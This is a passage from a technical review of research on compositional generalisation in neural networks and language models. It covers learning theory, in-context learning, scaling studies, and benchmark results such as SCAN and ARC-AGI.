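*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) describes a close counterpart to the two unconnected groups of numbers, and also predicts how long a network takes to find an answer that the data determine. The networks learn facts such as "b is one x-step away from a". Each entity has a position, which is a list of numbers, and each relation has a displacement. Training adjusts both until the position of a plus the displacement for x gives the position of b. The facts come from invented worlds that obey laws such as $r_z = r_x + r_y$, which means that one z-step covers the same distance as an x-step followed by a y-step. The network does not have these laws built in.

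Let $\delta(t)$ be the error in such a law, $r_x + r_y - r_z$, after training for a time $t$. For a network with one layer,

$$\delta(t) = \sum_k a_k\, \zeta_k\, e^{-\lambda_k t/\tau}$$

Each $k$ indexes one independent component of what the network has to learn, a particular mixture of positions and displacements. The component's initial error is $\zeta_k$, the degree to which the law depends on the component is $a_k$, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The value $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the training facts constrain the component. When $\lambda_k$ is large, the error soon disappears. When $\lambda_k$ is small, the network generalises late, and when it is zero, the error remains however long training lasts. A new fact can make a zero $\lambda_k$ positive, and every inference that depended on that component then becomes learnable at once.

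Rydel tested the predictions in 200 generated worlds. One-layer networks typically took between 4,000 and 21,438 passes through the training facts to master a law, depending on how many facts supported the law and how often they appeared. The theory predicted these times with a median error of zero, with the networks checked every 25 passes. In another experiment, the networks learned about two groups of entities that shared relations but had no facts connecting them. On average, they answered at most one of 80 questions about pairs from different groups. After learning one linking fact, one-layer networks answered an average of 77.8 questions and three-layer networks answered all 80, while copies without the link averaged fewer than one.

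One new fact was enough to produce this change, but one-layer networks still needed about 24,000 further passes to reach 72 correct answers, and three-layer networks about 2,250. While fitting the new fact, the network lost at least one fact it had already learned in 468 of 600 cases, and it recovered in all but one of these.

Rydel suggests that the same account explains why people may know how A relates to B and B to C without seeing how A relates to C, but did not test this on people. The networks were also linear, meaning that they only multiply and add, and the worlds were designed to be additive. The theory does not cover rules with an interaction, like the term with $c$.

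### What fixed features can add up

Adding positions suits Rydel's worlds because their laws are sums. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) asked what a learner can do with any rule if its features are fixed and training adjusts only the final weights. These learners, called kernel models, approximate some real networks, such as very wide ones. They were given inputs that already separate the parts, which should be the best case for combining those parts.

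For an input with two parts, a kernel model's answer on a training pair has the form

$$f = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

The last term lets the model fit any training data, but it is zero for any pair the model has not seen, so only the sum of the two parts remains. With more than two parts, the model can also use any smaller combinations that appeared in training.

A model of this kind therefore cannot learn sameness. Suppose that A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and that the model should answer 1 for two items of the same class and 0 otherwise. Among four pairs it has not seen, the answers for (A, C) and (D, F) should total 2, and those for (A, F) and (D, C) should total 0. But both totals equal $f_1(A) + f_1(D) + f_2(C) + f_2(F)$, so no choice of values works. The model can learn ordering, however, because "A is greater than B" needs only a rank for each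 item and a subtraction.

A kernel model can also get an additive task wrong. Training spreads the answer over all the available features, so part of it ends up in the term for the specific pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak. For sums of numbers centred on zero, they showed that the model multiplies every new answer by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

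where $p$ is the number of values that training pairs with everything, and $S$ measures how strongly the features represent single parts rather than whole pairs. $S$ is at most 0.5, and there $m$ is 1. With $p = 1$ and $S = 0.4$, $m$ is two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. With $p = 3$ it answers about 5.1.

In another task, a context cue decides which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the cue alone could predict two thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models relied on this shortcut and got every new combination wrong, while others with a different depth or type of unit got every one right.

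Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on ordinary image networks, trained in full on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs. The networks' answers to new sums shrank towards zero as predicted, and shrank less when the training set was larger. On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance. Training could change these networks' features, so the theory describes more than kernel models. However, it gives no numerical bounds for such networks, and nobody has tested it on large language models.

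Full training can overcome the limit on interactions. In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026), recurrent networks inferred hidden variables from noisy observations. Networks with fixed internal connections levelled off at the accuracy of an ideal observer that ignores interactions between the variables, while fully trained networks reached optimal accuracy.

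### Substituting fragments that behave alike

Transformers commonly handle a new combination by treating two fragments as interchangeable. The coverage principle, which Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) defined and measured in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, is based on this idea. In their basic task, a random table maps the first two symbols of the input to a hidden symbol, and a second random table maps the hidden symbol and the third input symbol to the answer. Suppose that "A B" and "C D" give the same hidden symbol, and that training includes "A B E", "C D E" and "A B F". Because "A B E" and "C D E" have the same answer, a learner can treat "A B" and "C D" as equivalent and use the answer to "A B F" for "C D F". Andreas's program made similar swaps before training, but here the fragments must also produce the same output.

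The coverage of a training set is every combination that can be reached from it by swapping fragments that share a context. With 50 symbols, 5,000 examples were enough to cover every test combination if one shared context counts as proof that two fragments are equivalent. The networks needed about 20,000 examples to succeed completely, and they learned combinations with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few.

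Chang and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to swaps needs roughly $n^{2.5 - 0.5/k}$ examples for $n$ symbols if it requires $k$ shared contexts. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as many examples, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The exponent rose to 2.58 with three steps instead of two, but did not change when the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

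The swaps stop working when a symbol affects the answer in two ways. If the second table also uses the second symbol, "A B" and "C D" are no longer interchangeable, even though they share a hidden symbol. In this case, transformers failed on many new combinations even after training on nearly all the others. One network reached 96 per cent accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate representation of the hidden symbol for each value of the second symbol. Training networks to write out the hidden symbol before the answer reduced the exponent for three steps to 1.76 but did not fully solve this problem.

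Chang and colleagues chose random tables so that the networks could use little except swaps. Their results show how transformers behave in that situation, but not how much of a language model's ability comes from swaps. The definitions also cover only inputs of fixed length with a one-symbol answer, which excludes SCAN. Chang and colleagues name two ways a network can get past the boundary. It can use a general property of an operation, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or it can reuse one operation in several places, which Csordás and colleagues encouraged by sharing weights between layers.

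Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to strings of letters. When each function was a random one-to-one table, transformers trained only on final answers scored 0 per cent on new sequences of every length. Transformers that also learned to write each intermediate string were nearly perfect.

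Even the first kind appeared to generalise with familiar functions, such as sorting or finding the most common letter, but many sequences of these functions are equivalent. For example, sorting a string and taking its most common letter gives the same result in either order. Accuracy was 4 per cent when no test sequence was equivalent to a trained one and 70 per cent when all were. A benchmark that counts a sequence as new because its steps come in a new order can therefore greatly overstate what a network has learned. The transformers that wrote out each step did worse the more the test put functions in positions where they had seldom appeared in training.

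### Networks whose parts match the task

Chang and colleagues' exponents describe networks without a built-in division into parts. A function of ten inputs with ten levels each has ten billion possible inputs. If the function is a sum of ten parts, each depending on one input, there are only 100 values to learn. A network made of ten small modules, each connected to the right input, could exploit this structure.

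Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) calculated how many training examples ordinary and modular networks need in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They used a common simplification, treating a network's output as a linear function of its weights. Under this simplification, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A modular network needs a number of examples that does not depend on the number of input dimensions, provided that the task has the same modular form, each module receives only a few dimensions, and the modules' outputs are added up.

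Networks with the right modular form did not always learn to use it. On a task built from sine waves, a modular network that started from random weights did worse than an ordinary one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore chose the starting weights with a separate procedure that looks for the input directions along which the training data are easiest to fit. The modules then lined up with the true parts of the task, and the network needed fewer examples than either of the other two. It also classified several photographs at once in combinations of classes that were new to it. Contrary to the theory, the number of examples it needed still grew with the number of dimensions. Boopathy and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training modules.

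### Whether size is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) argue in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks can generalise to new combinations without built-in modules if the data and the network are large enough. Each task combines a few modules from a larger set. A module is a matrix of weights, and the chosen matrices are each multiplied by a strength and added together to define a small network that produces the correct answers. The number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each combination. Redhardt and colleagues trained plain feed-forward networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest.

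Generalisation improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also generalised better, even though they had more capacity to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can represent all the tasks with a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising them takes exponentially many. They did not prove that gradient descent will find the compact solution.

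The results hold only if every module appears in the training tasks and the modules do not split into groups that are never combined with each other. If they did split this way, as with the two unconnected groups of numbers, different sets of modules would fit the training data equally well. A few rare modules also clearly lowered the scores, though a few very common ones did no harm.

In networks that generalised, a linear decoder could identify which modules a task used from the network's internal activity. Networks that failed had lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input explicitly included it. Four image generators drew prompts correctly more often for the types of prompt where linear decoding worked better, with an $R^2$ between 0.49 and 0.76. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes the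 stronger claim that vision embedding models need a linear code of this kind to generalise to new combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues succeeded where Wiedemer and colleagues' ordinary network failed, but the two studies used different training data. Wiedemer and colleagues held one sprite almost fixed while the other varied, so the training data included hardly any of the ways two sprites can combine. The network did well when they trained it on random combinations. A network that has to discover how the parts combine evidently needs wider coverage of the combinations than one whose designer has supplied $C$.

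The disagreement about size is harder to resolve. Chang and colleagues found that a network 20 times as large needed just as many examples. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim on visual puzzles and found no noticeable gain on new combinations between 1 million and 25 million weights, with 100,000 training examples each time. Some of Redhardt and colleagues' networks had fewer than a million weights and were probably too small for their tasks. If extra size helps only until a network is large enough for its task, that would explain all three results, but no experiment has tested this directly. More data of the same kind may not help either. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount of image data separately from its variety, and found that generalisation to new combinations depended on the data's variety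 rather than its amount.

Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process that produced real data is mostly unknown, so nobody can check in advance whether the coverage is sufficient. Evidence from pre-trained language models is consistent with the importance of coverage. Pruthi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to predict what programs output. Its accuracy rose substantially when training included other programs that computed the same function, and barely at all otherwise, although the programs also differed in ways that the researchers could not control. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on up to 250 examples of two operations used together. The share of two-step test problems that the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts rose from 0 to 33.6 per cent. The gain varied widely with the outer operation. The model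 solved 60 to 69 per cent of the problems for each of three outer operations, two of which change the size of a grid, and none when the outer operation was cropping.

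## Rules inferred from a prompt by large language models

Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in trillions of words of ordinary text, which exposes them to a huge variety of combinations. They can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, although nobody designs episodes to teach them this. Lake and Baroni had to teach their network that ability with 100,000 designed episodes.

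### Ordinary text as practice

A document can serve as an episode. A knitting pattern may define an abbreviation at the top and later use it in an instruction to work the stitch twice, and another pattern may define the same abbreviation differently. To predict the rest of the pattern well, a network has to get the abbreviation's meaning from the top of the page, much as MLC's network gets the meaning of "dax" from the study examples. The text also supplies the feedback, since the word that comes next is the correct answer. For these reasons Irie and Lake think ordinary text partly solves their Problem of Incentive and Practice. They expect networks to practise composition wherever a text introduces a concept and soon uses it in a new combination, but think rare combinations may need purpose-made training.

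Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give a mathematical version of this argument. The loss on a text of $L$ words is a sum over positions, and each term has a lower limit:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell, \qquad c_\ell \ge h_\ell$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the network's average loss on word $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the uncertainty a perfect predictor would still have about that word after reading all the words before it. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, $h_\ell$ never rises as $\ell$ grows. A network close to the minimum loss must therefore predict later words better than earlier ones whenever the earlier words help predict the later ones.

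Suppose that each document records the tosses of one coin. In half of the documents the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and in the other half tails 90 per cent. The uncertainty about the first toss is 1 bit. After one toss it drops to about 0.68 bits, and with more tosses it approaches 0.47. A network that ignored the earlier tosses would stay at 1 bit, so training pushes it to work out from the context which coin it is dealing with. Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences with known statistics, and the loss at each position converged to the predicted curve. The argument applies to any network design, but only to new documents of the kinds found in training, so it does not show that a network can learn a kind of rule that none of its training documents contained.

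Real text rarely contains lists of inputs and outputs like those in a prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in it: pairs of phrases in the same document that follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, they trained a language model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether this improved its prediction of the later one. The two phrases were on average 343 tokens (words or pieces of words) apart.

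The researchers then replaced the last word of the later phrase in each pair with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Accuracy on simple tasks with examples in the prompt, such as turning "fly" into "flew", fell by 51 per cent relative to models that continued training on unaltered text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it by 2 per cent. The models could already use examples before the experiment, so the result shows that such pairs maintain the ability, and they probably also produce it.

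### Which training data produce learning from context

An experiment with artificial data can vary one property of the training set at a time. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a transformer on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the network to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, unlike the words in MLC's episodes, so the network could store the labels in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the network could instead look up its label there.

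To test for in-context learning, the researchers used two kinds of character that were new to the network and gave them labels at random in each sequence. To test what the weights had stored, they used familiar characters that did not occur earlier in the sequence. Four properties of the training data increased in-context learning:

- Burstiness: the character to be labelled had often appeared several times just before, as a rare name does in a news story.
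- Many kinds of character, each of them rare. Going from 100 kinds to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and going to 12,800 improved it further.
- Several possible labels for each kind, with one of them used consistently within a sequence, as with words that have several meanings.
- Variation within a kind, such as the handwriting of 20 different people.

Burstiness and a large number of rare kinds were both necessary for learning from context. Both also reduced how much the network stored in its weights, and a network did both kinds of learning well only when some kinds were much more common than others. A Zipf distribution gives the kind at rank $x$, counting from the most common, a probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, all kinds are equally common, and the network learned only from context. With $\alpha = 1$, it stored the ten most common kinds in its weights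 and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this distribution with $\alpha$ close to 1.

Recurrent networks of the same size never rose above chance on the in-context test. This does not contradict Riechers and colleagues, whose argument concerns networks that have nearly reached the minimum loss, and who do not predict what happens when the labels change. Recurrent networks can learn from context, but they seem to need training designed more deliberately for it than transformers do. Irie and Lake cite a 2001 experiment in which a recurrent network learned to do so from episodes designed so that no other strategy would work.

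Later work showed that in-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a simplified version of the task, with two labelled characters in each sequence, and tested them with the two labels swapped. Early in training, the networks followed the swapped labels. Much later, they gave the label that the character had carried in training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. This hybrid strategy uses the context to narrow down the options and the weights to choose between them.

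Both strategies relied on the same attention heads in the second layer, and the switch between them came from a change in the first layer. In-context learning lasted when Singh and colleagues made the character to be labelled identical to its earlier copy, instead of a different drawing of it. These networks were tiny and could get every training answer right with either strategy. Large language models may retain in-context learning because their training documents keep introducing names and abbreviations that the models cannot have stored.

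### Generalising by rule or by resemblance

A network that learns from examples in its context might generalise by resemblance instead of by rule. For example, a prompt might label a red square and a blue square "dax" and a blue circle "wif", then ask for the label of a red circle. The simplest rule that fits the examples uses only shape, which makes the red circle a "wif". Overall resemblance doesn't decide between the labels, because the red circle shares its colour with a "dax" and its shape with a "wif".

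Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave transformers this problem, with two-part vectors in place of shapes and colours. When the networks learned the examples through their weights, they always followed the rule. When they had practised in-context learning on other examples and were then given these in the input, they chose each label half the time. The practice had not favoured either approach, so the networks apparently had a bias towards resemblance when they learned from context. Adding layers, heads or classes did not change this, but practice on sequences that required the rule did. MLC's episodes also require rules, so they provide this kind of practice.

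Language models fell in between. Given the problem in words, a model with 70 billion weights leaned towards the rule. Models with 7 billion and 1 billion weights did so less, and the smallest relied almost entirely on resemblance. The researchers suggest that because language is full of rules, large models trained on it learn to look for rules in the context, while small models do not.

A later experiment found that a language model generalised by rule better from facts in its prompt than from facts stored in its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same made-up facts either as text in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. For example, the model was given "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested on the reverse,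 that glon are less dangerous than femp.

In a similar test with descriptions of fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model got almost none of the reversed questions right, because it tended to answer with names it had been trained to produce. When all the facts were in the prompt instead, the model got nearly all of these questions right. Prompting also worked better than fine-tuning for simple logical inferences and for new combinations of rules in an invented procedure that resembles taking a derivative. Neither method did well when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer everything else from it. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write inferences from the facts and added these to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning often did better than prompting.

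The two experiments used different models, one trained from scratch and the other pre-trained on a large part of the internet. They also tested different kinds of generalisation, with the first testing whether the model preferred the simplest rule for a label and the second whether it could reverse a statement. Learning through the weights sometimes works better even for a pre-trained model. In *Compositional-ARC*, for example, models trained on ARC puzzles could combine three transformations only after their weights were adjusted on the examples.

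### GPT-4 on the coloured-circle task

In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave their own task to the best OpenAI models they could use. Each prompt contained the 14 study examples as text, followed by either one query or all ten. They repeated each test ten times with different words and colours.

| Model and prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, ten queries at once, shortest examples first | 58.0% |
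| GPT-4, one query at a time | 39.0% |
| GPT-4, ten queries at once, after five practice episodes | 33.0% |
| GPT-4, ten queries at once, random order | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5, shortest examples first | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, random order | 17% |
| People | 80.7% |
| MLC, average run | 92.9–96.8% |

The best condition made the task easier, because the queries were sorted by the length of their answers, which partly revealed those lengths. The practice episodes from MLC's training set made GPT-4 perform worse, although 100,000 of them had taught MLC's small network the task.

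One possible defence of meta-learning is that children, like language models, get their compositional skill from practice on a great variety of tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas think GPT-4's score of 58 per cent casts doubt on this idea, because the model had read an enormous range of text and still did badly. The score was weak evidence even at the time. Answers were limited to 32 tokens for a single query and 256 for all ten, which left almost no room to work anything out, and the drop from 58 to 14 per cent shows how much the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 also did far better in the experiment by Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, where it proposed rules and an interpreter applied them.

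Lake and Baroni expected future models to improve, but said their result would still be valuable because researchers can use a small network to find out which kind of training is responsible for success on the task. Nobody appears to have published scores on this exact task for the models of late 2025 or 2026. A high score would no longer settle the dispute about next-word training, because newer models are also trained to solve problems step by step, with rewards for correct answers.

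### Writing out the intermediate steps

The limit on answer length matters because transformers combine rules much better when they can write down partial results. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers from scratch to apply chains of five functions to a string of six symbols. Each function either replaced every symbol using a fixed table or reordered the symbols. For instance, reversing 314159 gives 951413, and adding one to each digit, with 9 becoming 0, then gives 062524. In the direct format, the network had to produce 062524 immediately, while in the step-by-step format it wrote 951413 first.

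Each of the five places in the chain could apply one of its own four functions or leave the string unchanged, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 chains. If any of the 20 functions can go in any place, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million. Transformers trained on a small number of chains generalised to a large share of the rest, and did better when they wrote out the steps. However, they failed on some chains that moved a function from the place it had always occupied in training. Pruthi and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026, and an even larger gap between results with and without written steps.

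Writing out intermediate steps helps because one layer of an ordinary transformer cannot use a function that only another layer has learned. After writing a partial result, the network runs through all its layers again for the next function, so it needs only one copy of each function. Ramesh and colleagues found that attention layers selected which function to apply and feed-forward layers applied it, much like the division between lookup and addition that Exoo and colleagues described.

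Writing out steps also let a language model solve SCAN without further training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting. The model first breaks a long command into shorter ones, so that "jump around right thrice" becomes "jump right", "jump around right" and then the whole command. It then translates these in order, and each answer stays in the prompt to help with the next. With 14 worked examples, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code got at least 99 per cent of SCAN right, even on the length split. With prompts that showed step-by-step working but didn't split up the command, it got 16 per cent.

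The prompt's design explains part of this result. The researchers knew SCAN's grammar and chose examples to match. The model also wrote repetitions in a Python-like shorthand, which an ordinary program expanded into actions, so it never had to count out 48 actions itself. Stopping too early had been a main cause of failure for the first networks on SCAN. Still, the method turned a test of productivity into a series of short, familiar problems, which the model could solve and combine even though it had failed when given the whole problem at once.

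### Invented languages and formal grammars

Recent tests of language models differ in how much of the rule the model has to infer. At one extreme, the prompt states the rule and the model only has to apply it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) asks models to write a 20-sentence story in an altered English where every clause has a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw", as in "The cat slept danceqw on the mat". One version of the prompt adds that the extra verb should feel random, so the model can't simply use a synonym. No existing text follows this rule, so a model must combine it with the grammar it already has. The paper takes its results as evidence that models abstract through meaning, but this is the easiest kind of test because the rule is stated in plain English.

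Rules are much harder for models to apply when they form a formal grammar. Petty and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RELIC, in which a model must decide whether a grammar in the prompt can produce a given string. The researchers can raise the difficulty by enlarging the grammar or lengthening the string, and can calculate how much work a correct method should need. Models did poorly on the harder problems, where they wrote less rather than more and switched from working through the grammar to guessing. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the eight models tested, so the results describe the models of early 2025. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers, told the site that the failures showed a need for stronger models, not that language models cannot reason.

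Models also showed clear limits in 2025 on tests where they have to find the rule themselves. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, contestants work out the grammar of an unfamiliar real language from a few translated examples. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, a post by the blogger yongzx, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro got 8 of 98 questions from the 2025 contest right. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) had models read a random walk through a hidden arrangement of states, then use that arrangement to solve a new task from a few examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did not fully solve it, but many of these reasoning models did markedly better than open models. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 series, and neither result shows how current models would do.

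Results differed for simpler rules. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* describes a Brown University experiment that tested whether language models can infer abstract logical rules from examples, and reports that they rivalled people.

### Abstract grid puzzles

The latest scores come from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles like Chollet's original ones, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of games in which the player also has to discover the goal. The table combines figures from three reports. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives the first score for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares it with a second score, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

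| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Competition winner, 2026 | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, special adapter | 100% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because the competition and the tests of OpenAI's models ran under different conditions. Four teams passed the grand-prize threshold of 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with systems that anyone can download and run offline. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model and manages its notes. ARC Prize's harness lets a model select which notes to carry forward, and the test with it cost $26,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* sets each model's score against its cost per task, because ARC Prize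 considers solving problems efficiently to be part of intelligence.

Grid puzzles no longer mark a limit on what AI systems can infer from a few examples, but they are weaker evidence about how the systems do it. The competition's test puzzles are private, which stops a system from memorising the answers, but developers can train on thousands of similar puzzles that use the same kinds of operation, such as moving, reflecting and recolouring. The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent also came without any change to the model. Zeng and colleagues had seen a similar gap with Claude Fable 5, so a score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects both the model and its harness.

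### Unknown training data and the use of code

Anyone can check that "jump twice" is missing from SCAN's training set, but nobody outside the company can make such a check for a commercial language model. *COGITAO* includes an experiment in which frontier models received five examples of grid transformations and were then tested on a combination that either appeared in those examples or didn't. The paper presents the results only as a reference point, because its benchmark is meant to judge a model in light of a known training set. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why the uncertainty about training data matters. If a model gets a new problem right, the examples may have taught it a new pattern, or they may only have prompted it to use something it already knew.

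Goodale and Mascarenhas refer to the three function words in the coloured-circle task as "thrice", "surround" and "after", and the labels fit. A language model already knows these operations from English, so it only has to work out which made-up word stands for which operation. A learner without English would also have to discover the operations. MLC's network has a similar advantage, since most test grammars reuse forms from its training. The participants in the human experiment knew English too, so the comparison between people and language models is fair in this respect, but success would not show that either can infer an unfamiliar kind of rule.

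Randomly generated rules are a better test. MLC's meta-grammar produces many functions that no English word expresses. A model that handles many of these, in chains and with arguments of any length, cannot be retrieving whole rules from memory. It could still build them from familiar operations like copying and reordering, as a compositional learner should.

Another problem with comparing models to people is that the two are rarely tested under the same conditions. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested both on phrases built from personal relations, such as "Ann's friend's parent". The models had the task explained in text, with a fully worked example. The people were paid online participants working under time pressure, and the budget did not cover testing them on the most complex phrases.

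Webb and colleagues (2025) studied analogy problems that other researchers had altered to make them less like anything in the training data. Critics had cited poor scores on such problems as evidence that language models don't really reason by analogy. Models that could write and run code solved the altered versions too, which Webb and colleagues count as further evidence of a general capacity for analogy.

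Whether it matters that a model writes code depends on the claim being tested. A model that writes a correct program for a hidden rule has found the rule and stated it precisely. But running the program on a new input doesn't show that the network itself can combine the parts of the rule, because the interpreter does that, without error. Written reasoning is an intermediate case, since the network produces every step but each step is short and the partial results are written out as symbols. For Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about the network itself, the most relevant evidence is therefore current models' scores when they must answer immediately, without writing code or reasoning first, together with findings from inside the network, such as the attention heads that Yang and colleagues found to act on variables.
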